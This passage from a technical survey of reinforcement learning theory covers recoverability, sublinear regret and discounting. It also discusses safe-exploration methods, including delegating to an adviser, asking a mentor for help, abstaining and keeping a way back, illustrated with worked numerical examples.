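With a fixed γ, recoverability is very hard to satisfy. In the rich building with γ = 0.99, an agent that has acted optimally is in the workshop, where its relative value is 1. An agent that has stayed in the office can reach only 0.99, because it still has to make the walk, which brings no reward. This difference never shrinks, so the environment is not recoverable. It would be recoverable if the reward for the walk approached 1 over time, for example if it were 1 − 1/t at step t. Leike notes that under geometric discounting the environment has to allow ever faster recovery, and that communicating MDPs therefore generally fail the condition.

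If the horizon grows, the environment does not have to change. Leike suggests the weights

wₜ = e^(−√t)/√t

for which Wₜ is about 2e^(−√t). Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures the horizon of such weights by the ratio Wₜ/wₜ, which equals 1/(1−γ) for geometric discounting. Here it is about 2√t, so the agent looks 100 steps ahead at step 2,500 and 2,000 steps ahead at step one million. The unpaid walk costs about 1/(2√t) of the relative value, which goes to 0.

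The longer the way back, the longer it takes for the reward lost along it to become negligible, as in the earlier example of a corridor of 1,000 unpaid steps that leads back to a job paying 1 per step.

| Step at which it turns back | Horizon | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.008 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 0.995 |

With γ = 0.99, the relative value of walking back is 0.00004 at every step. With a growing horizon, every finite communicating MDP is recoverable. Leike extends this result to cases where the agent only partly observes the state.

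Leike also reports that a Bayesian agent considering only ergodic MDPs becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows, because exploring the whole MDP takes up a shrinking share of the horizon. With a bounded horizon, a bad prior can keep the same agent from ever exploring enough.

### How the conditions are related

Five environments show how the conditions differ. In the fourth, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight and so on, whatever the agent does.

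| Environment | Safe (γ = 0.99) | Value-stable | Trap-free | Recoverable (γ = 0.99) | Recoverable (horizon 2√t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain prediction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rich building | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tower without a slide | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Rewards in doubling blocks | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Heaven and hell | no | no | no | no | no |

Every safe environment is recoverable for the same γ, because its optimal value doesn't depend on the past. It is also value-stable, because after any history an agent that knows the environment can expect a reward of (1−γ)v at each step, and large deviations from this average become exponentially unlikely as the run goes on.

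Value-stability and recoverability do not imply each other. The rich building is value-stable but not recoverable with γ = 0.99. The environment with doubling blocks is recoverable, since actions make no difference, but its average reward swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Value-stability requires a long-run average to return to, and this environment has none.

### From convergence to sublinear regret

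Recoverability allows us to infer something about regret from asymptotic optimality. Leike proves that an agent's regret R(m) is sublinear if the environment is recoverable, the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discount weights satisfy three conditions:

- every weight is positive;
- the weights never increase;
- the horizon grows more slowly than t.

Leike defines the horizon Hₜ(ε) as the number of steps after which less than a fraction ε of the total weight Wₜ remains. The third condition is that Hₜ(ε)/t must go to 0 for every ε.

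The proof compares the agent's policy π with any competitor π′, including one that knows the environment and maximises reward over exactly m steps.

1. By recoverability, the two have almost the same prospects at late steps. The average of U* along the competitor's histories is close to the average of U* along the agent's histories.
2. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's own relative value is close to U* along its own histories.
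3. The competitor's relative value cannot exceed U* along the competitor's histories. So from any late step on, the competitor's expected discounted reward is at most slightly higher than the agent's.
4. A lemma based on Hutter's work converts this statement about discounted rewards into one about plain sums.

Traps would make the first step fail. An agent that has destroyed itself still satisfies the second step, but its U* is 0 while the competitor's may be 1.

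The lemma also shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the competitor's advantage in relative value is below ε from step t₀ on. Then

R(m) ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1+ε)/(1−ε) · H_m(ε)

With Leike's weights, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the horizon H_m(ε) is about 9,200 steps at m = 1 million, and the regret is at most about 29,000, or 0.029 per step. At m = 100 million, the regret is at most 0.011 per step. Since the advantage eventually falls below any ε, the regret per step goes to 0. The theorem gives no rate, because asymptotic optimality gives no bound on t₀.

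The same argument gives a weaker result for an agent with an error bound for a single ε and δ. In a recoverable environment with fixed γ, the agent's regret per step eventually falls to at most about (1−γ)ε + δ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.1.

Thompson sampling converges in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, so it has sublinear regret whenever that environment is recoverable. Leike and colleagues conclude that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

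### Dropping a condition

If some weights are zero, rewards at those steps don't affect the agent's value. Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step, but every even step has weight 0. It can idle at all even steps without any shortfall in value, yet its regret is half the number of steps. The same happens if the even steps have positive weights that become negligible compared with those of the odd steps.

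Leike's example for the third condition is less convincing, because the agent it describes would not be asymptotically optimal. Leike argues that if the horizon grows in proportion to t, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its horizon exploring and so lose a fixed share of all its reward. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), for which Wₜ = 1/t, a robot that idles from step t to step 1.1t loses 9 per cent of its relative value at step t, however large t is, so its shortfall does not go to 0. Hutter finds weights of this kind appealing because the agent becomes more farsighted with age, much as people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. Hutter also proves for fixed reward sequences that if the horizon grows linearly or more slowly and the discounted value converges, the average reward converges to the same limit.

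The theorem fails when the horizon grows faster than linearly. With the weights 1/(t · ln² t), Wₜ is about 1/ln t, and idling from step t to step 2t loses a share of about ln 2/ln t, which is 5 per cent at one million steps and goes to 0 as t grows. A robot that takes such breaks more and more rarely is asymptotically optimal, but by the end of each break it has lost half of all the reward it could have earned so far. Such long horizons would make even the tower without a slide recoverable, but the theorem no longer applies. The useful horizons grow without limit but more slowly than t.

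Without recoverability, even the policy with the optimal discounted value can have linear regret, as it did for the robot choosing between two corridors. Leike and colleagues therefore call the assumption necessary. Regret can still be sublinear in some environments that violate it. The rich building is not recoverable with γ = 0.99, but a robot whose value converges to the optimal value there will spend nearly all its time in the workshop, so its regret is sublinear.

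The converse of the theorem is false. The robot that idles only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is not asymptotically optimal in mean, but its regret is only 20 after a million steps.

### Checking the assumption during a run

All these conditions concern histories that the agent has not produced. Value-stability and safety must hold after every possible history, and recoverability compares the optimal policy with the worst one, but a run produces only one history. For any finite run, there is an environment consistent with it in which the agent can recover from any later mistake, and another in which the next untried action leads to a trap. Unless the agent can rule one out beforehand, it cannot use data from the run to tell which one it is in.

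Successful recoveries are only limited evidence that an agent will be able to recover again. Suppose a robot has entered a cellar and climbed out. In an MDP, it can expect to find the same way out next time, but in an environment that depends on the whole history, the door may lock permanently on the tenth visit.

An agent in a finite MDP with observable states could in principle try every action in every state to confirm that it can always recover. But by then it would have taken every risk that the recoverability assumption was supposed to rule out. Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that an agent that keeps trying everything will be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

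We learn little about rare dangers from repeated trials. If an action has been harmless 1,000 times, we can conclude with 99 per cent confidence only that its risk is below about 0.46 per cent per use. To be equally confident that an agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million further uses, we would need about 460 million harmless trials.

Support for the assumption therefore has to come mainly from outside the run, for example from knowing how the environment was built. A designer may know that a simulator resets or that a game has no dead ends. For machines in the physical world, such knowledge is often evidence against the assumption. Hutter remarks that the real world is not ergodic, since a lost arm does not grow back.

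*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* avoids the assumption by letting the agent ask a mentor what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before, so it does not have to test whether an unfamiliar action is a trap. Under further assumptions, including that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones, its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer. The mentor's reward is calculated over the states the mentor would have reached from the same start, so the comparison includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap early.

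## Choosing an agent when a good bound is not enough

If an agent can recover from every mistake, an error bound guarantees it a certain amount of reward. Even then, Sunehag and Hutter warn against choosing an agent just because it has the lowest bound, since methods designed to achieve low bounds can spend a lot of time on tests that have no chance of increasing the reward.

### Tests that cannot pay off

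Sunehag and Hutter's example has three options, which we can think of as jobs, each with a fixed reward per step. The agent knows only the possible range of each reward.

| Job | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.525 |

If only A and B are available, the robot has no reason to try A, because A's highest possible reward is lower than B's lowest. But an agent that explores whatever it is most uncertain about tries A first, since A's range of possible rewards is three times as wide as B's. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent by Lattimore and Hutter, maximises the information it expects to gain during its exploration phases. If the robot considers all rewards in a range equally likely and measures them to the nearest hundredth, learning A's reward gives it 4.9 bits of information and learning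 B's gives it 3.3. BayesExp would therefore explore A, although knowing A's reward can't change which job the robot should do.

Such tests are useful for proving error bounds, because the proof has to show that the agent eventually runs out of environments to rule out, and testing the most uncertain option tends to rule out the most. MERL would skip A because it tests only policies that are optimal in some remaining model. But suppose we add a job D with a reward between 0.6 and 0.9. MERL would test C before D because C's range is wider, and that test would be unnecessary if D gives more than 0.85.

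Whether the robot should try C when B is the only alternative depends on how many steps remain. Suppose B is known to give 0.75 and all rewards in C's range are considered equally likely. Trying C for one step lowers the expected reward on that step by 0.225. There is about a 15 per cent chance that C is better than B, and if it is, the average improvement is 0.05. The trial therefore raises the expected reward at each later step by 0.0077, so it is worthwhile if at least 30 more steps follow.

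An optimistic agent makes these choices by comparing best cases. It ignores A and tries C, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. It checks whether an option is as good as it might be, and never uses a step to find out exactly how bad a poor option is.

### Rationality axioms that allow optimism

Sunehag and Hutter propose combining error bounds with a requirement that the agent act rationally. They divide an agent into two parts. One part maintains a finite set of environments that the agent considers plausible, and the other chooses an action given that set. Axioms of rationality restrict how the agent may choose, while error bounds and convergence theorems help the designer decide which environments to include in the set.

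The axioms are about bets. A bet assigns a reward, which may be negative, to each possible outcome. In the strict version:

- the agent accepts or rejects every bet, or is indifferent;
- it accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite bet, in which all gains and losses change places;
- it accepts all sums and positive multiples of bets that it accepts;
- it accepts every bet that wins in all outcomes.

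Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves as if it had assigned one fixed probability to each outcome and accepted bets based on their expected reward. If the bets are policies, the agent is Bayesian.

The looser version weakens the second axiom. An agent that rejects a bet must still accept the opposite one, but it may also accept both. It then behaves as if it had several probability distributions and accepted a bet whenever the expected reward is positive under at least one of them.

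Suppose the robot's estimates of the probability that the building is rich range from 5 to 30 per cent. One bet wins 5 if the building is rich and loses 1 if it is poor. At 30 per cent its expected reward is 0.8, so the robot accepts. The opposite bet loses 5 if the building is rich and wins 1 if it is poor. At 5 per cent its expected reward is 0.7, so the robot accepts this one too. A bookmaker who sold the robot both bets at once for 0.1 each would make a certain profit of 0.2. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent choosing policies does not take several bets at a time. It also often learns the outcome of a bet only by accepting it, and learning this early can increase its later rewards.

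For a set of environments ν, with V_ν(π) for the value of policy π in ν, the two kinds of agent choose as follows:

Bayesian: the policy π with the highest Σ w_ν V_ν(π), where w_ν is the probability of ν

Optimist: the policy π with the highest V_ν(π) in any environment ν of the set

Sunehag and Hutter consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its whole life. Job C shows why other agents may need the looser axioms. A Bayesian robot that can plan 100 steps ahead will try C, but one that can plan only ten steps ahead will not, even if it will work for years. An optimistic robot tries C without having to plan that far ahead.

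Under either version of the axioms, the exploration phases of MERL and BayesExp are irrational. Sunehag and Hutter therefore construct an algorithm that discards models by MERL's criteria but always acts optimistically on those that remain. For deterministic environments, they also reduce the error bound by describing the class with "laws" that each predict only part of what happens. If each of 20 rooms can pay one of two wages, there are about a million possible buildings but only 40 laws, one for each wage in each room. The improved bound grows with the number of laws instead of buildings.

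### Ruling out disasters first

The axioms do not protect an optimistic agent from traps. Suppose a robot can work for a reward of 0.9 per step or pull a lever. In one of the 100 environments in its set, the lever gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the other 99 it destroys the robot. With γ = 0.99, pulling the lever has a value of 100 in the best case and working has a value of 90, so the optimist pulls the lever. It would do so no matter how many fatal environments we added. A Bayesian robot that considers all 100 environments equally likely gives the lever a value of 1 and keeps working.

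As a remedy, Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that is pessimistic first. It rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment of its set, then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions. This robot keeps working, but its error bound now applies to a reduced problem without the lever. If the lever is harmless, the robot falls 10 short of the true optimal value at every step, but none of these steps counts as an error in the reduced problem.

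In the heaven and hell example, the pessimist rules out both doors, but the agent has to take one, so it must reconsider both. The same problem arises at every step with the class of all environments, because for every action the class contains an environment in which that action is fatal. The remedy works only if some action is always harmless in every environment in the class. A designer who can guarantee this already knows a lot about the true environment. The methods below get this knowledge from other people, a safe default action, or the agent's beliefs about what it can undo.

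### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent an adviser. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates, which means it watches the adviser act in its place. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes a finite MDP and how the adviser behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must avoid any action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run (and so avoid traps), and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed p. An adviser that picks at random among safe actions can meet both conditions, so an agent that always delegates may earn little.

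Kosoy's algorithm uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose its actions. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser. In the heaven and hell example, the adviser would take the left door under one hypothesis and the right door under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates once and ends up in heaven.

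Regret here is the optimal value minus the agent's value, both measured at the first step, so it includes everything the agent loses in a trap. For a fixed list of hypotheses, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(−3/4) and, with high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps loses at most 10 per cent of the highest possible value and delegates at most ten times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, the limits are 1 per cent and 100 delegations.

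The constants are large, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that each lose about 9 in reward, the regret bound is these figures multiplied by 134 and by a constant that Kosoy does not specify. Even if that constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 320 million steps. The designer also has to fix γ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

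### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, an agent can eventually get advice about every one of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that may never see the same situation twice. The agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding it in the current situation, and the agent's chance of avoiding it over all T steps is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes these probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

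To use the mentor's answers in other situations, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers and assume "local generalization", which means that if two situations are a distance d apart, taking the mentor's action for the first in the second is at most L·d riskier than taking the mentor's action for the second, where L is a constant.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some problems where the mentor never would. To illustrate their construction, let each situation be a random number between 0 and 1, let L = 1, and divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe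 in another. The wrong action's risk rises from 0 at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, as fast as local generalization allows.

If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action in about 45 per cent of all steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about 1 in 77,000.

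The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is not too complex. Plaut and colleagues require that the class have a finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. The weaker requirement of a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not cluster too much. Their algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor's answers, and uses these weights to propose an action. The agent takes that action only if the mentor took it in an earlier situation close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks for help. Wrong actions are therefore rare, and each occurs near a situation in which the mentor did the same thing, so it adds little risk. As T grows, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving the whole run goes to 0.

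*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from survival to reward. The proof splits the agent's regret against the mentor into two parts. Action-based regret is what the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states it visits. State-based regret is what it loses by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. An agent in hell has no action-based regret, because the mentor could do no better there, but its state-based regret grows by 1 per step.

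An error count leaves out this state-based part. To limit it, the agent must depart from the mentor's course very rarely, because a single departure can lose up to T steps of reward. The total risk over the run must go to 0 as T grows, not just the average risk per step. The earlier algorithm achieves this, and multiplying its total risk by T still gives sublinear regret.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is again the number of dimensions. The table shows this quantity as a share of all steps.

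| Dimensions n | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

In a problem with many dimensions, the agent would therefore need help most of the time. It also has to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem. Because it learns only from the mentor, it is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. Kosoy's agent can approach the optimum with a mediocre adviser, but it needs finitely many states and hypotheses.

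### Mentee

Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues propose in their paper on destruction, is a Bayesian agent designed for all computable environments. It does not rely on similarity between situations. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it either maximises its expected value or lets the mentor act, and the probability that it lets the mentor act is higher when it expects to learn more from watching. The information it expects from watching for m steps can add at most 1/(m(m+1)) to this probability, so at most 1/2 for one step and 1/6 for two. Over all m, these maximum contributions add up to 1.

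If the agent's horizon is bounded, two results hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0, and Mentee's value eventually stays above any level lower than the mentor's:

lim inf ( V(Mentee, hₜ) − V(mentor, hₜ) ) ≥ 0

Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has little left to learn from watching the mentor, it can predict how much reward the mentor's policy would bring, and it would adopt that policy if its own brought less. The mentor need not be near optimal, and Mentee may surpass them.

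However, both values in this guarantee are calculated from Mentee's own history hₜ. If Mentee destroys itself, its value and the mentor's are both 0 from then on, and the guarantee still holds. The theorem therefore has the same flaw as an error count. Mentee's protection comes from its design, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can presumably recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues say that this does not make the agent safe overall, because it may generalise badly and destroy itself while maximising reward. Kosoy's agent is more restricted, since it acts on its own only where the adviser might do the same.

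A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor reliably recognises danger in time, because the mentor interferes less. But a person may avoid a long and unusual sequence of actions without knowing that it is dangerous, and then fail to object when an agent begins it.

They tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each cell contained a reward dispenser with probability 0.2 and a trap with the same probability. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Traps gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

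Mentee earned more reward, on average over 20 runs, than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other three learning agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in 6.7 per cent of steps. The mentor's random walks still reduced Mentee's performance, because after each one Mentee was slow to return to a dispenser it had already found.

This experiment measured the average reward over the whole run, so it included the losses from traps, which the theorem does not. But the conditions suited Mentee. The mentor never made a fatal mistake, and a trap took away 40 times as much per step as a dispenser gave on average. Every agent also started with the information that a cell could only be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so none faced an unknown kind of danger.

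### Abstaining when no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent sees a situation, again described by n numbers, and can either abstain for a reward of 0 or apply an already trained policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward is positive in one standard situation, and it differs between any two situations by at most L times the distance between them.

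Many learning algorithms start by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that, for some reward function, the first trial has an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are so common that the average distance from the standard situation is infinite. Avoiding trials can also fail. If every situation is at distance T from the standard one, an agent risks losing about L·T with a single trial, but if it never tries, it may miss a reward of 1 at each of T steps. No algorithm has sublinear regret in this case.

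Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is pessimistic far from the standard situation and optimistic near it, much like the agent that Sunehag and Hutter suggest. The algorithm always abstains at distances above roughly ln T. Closer in, it divides the space into small cubes and applies the policy in each cube until the results show that the reward there is negative. With T = 1 million and L = 1, the boundary is at a distance of 13.8, so the expected loss from a single trial is at most about 14. Liaw and Plaut prove that the regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

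The agent's caution is a drawback in unusual situations. If the probability of a distance above r is 1/r, about 7 per cent of situations in this example lie beyond the boundary, and the agent abstains in all of them, even if the policy would have worked well. As with asking for help, the bound gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

This model has no traps, because the agent's actions do not affect which situations come next. A loss of one million ruins a run of a million steps but hardly matters in a run of a trillion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given run length T. By contrast, a robot that has destroyed itself could not make up for the loss in a longer run.

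### Keeping a way back

The agent that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 needs neither a mentor nor a safe default because, as Cohen and colleagues summarise it, the agent takes only actions from which it can probably return. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate its chances of returning. Plaut and colleagues note that this work gives no regret bound.

A robot with this rule would enter a cellar only if it was confident it could climb out again. If the robot explores a lot, it has to be very confident, because small risks add up over many trips, as they did for the robot that kept touching a live cable.

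The rule also excludes irreversible steps that would do no harm. A robot that arrives in a crate would have to stay there if it couldn't get back in after leaving. In the heaven and hell example, neither door lets the agent return, so the rule excludes both, as pessimism does. The agent can also misjudge whether a step is reversible if its beliefs are wrong. If it wrongly assumes that every cellar has a ladder, it will climb down into one that has none and be unable to get out.

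Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) try to learn from data which steps are reversible. If one state always comes before another in past runs, their method infers that the agent cannot return from the later state to the earlier one. According to Plaut and colleagues, this method has no formal regret guarantee either. The agent also learns nothing from the order of past states about a room that nobody has entered.

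### Counting errors against the Bayes-optimal policy

In 2009, Kolter and Ng proposed still counting errors, but measuring them against the value of the Bayes-optimal policy instead of the optimal value. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward under the agent's current beliefs, so this benchmark does not require the agent to explore when its beliefs make exploration unattractive. A robot that assigns a 1 per cent probability to the building being rich and stays in the office makes no errors by this standard, even if the building is rich.

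*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) explains why a weaker benchmark may be useful. PAC-MDP algorithms often explore so much that they collect little reward for a long time. Papers on these algorithms have rarely included experiments, or have tuned them in ways that invalidate the guarantee.

Kawaguchi compares MBIE, a PAC-MDP algorithm whose error bound has the same order as R-MAX's, with BOLT. BOLT is near-optimal by the Bayesian standard on all but about H²SA/(ε²(1−γ)²) steps, where H is the number of steps it plans ahead. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and H = 100, BOLT's expression is 4 × 10⁹ and MBIE's is 4 × 10¹⁴. Kawaguchi also defines a range of benchmarks between the Bayesian and PAC-MDP standards, each based on how well an agent could do with h more samples of every state-action pair. A small h requires less exploration, and a large enough h gives the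 usual PAC-MDP guarantee.

All these versions still have the self-destruct flaw, because they evaluate both the agent and the benchmark from the state the agent has reached. A robot that knowingly presses a fatal switch at the first step still makes only one error.

The new benchmark does not distinguish this robot from one that takes a reasonable risk. Suppose another robot can work for a reward of 0.9 per step or pull a lever that gives 1 per step forever with probability 0.95 and otherwise destroys the robot. With γ = 0.99, pulling the lever has an expected value of 95 and working has a value of 90, so the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the lever. If the lever turns out to be fatal, the robot's true value at that step was 0 while the benchmark was 95. This counts as one error, although the robot followed the Bayes-optimal policy.

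We can tell the two robots apart by comparing expected values at the first step, under the robot's initial beliefs. By this measure, the robot that pulls the lever has a shortfall of 0. If it had pressed a switch it knew to be fatal, its shortfall would have been 95.
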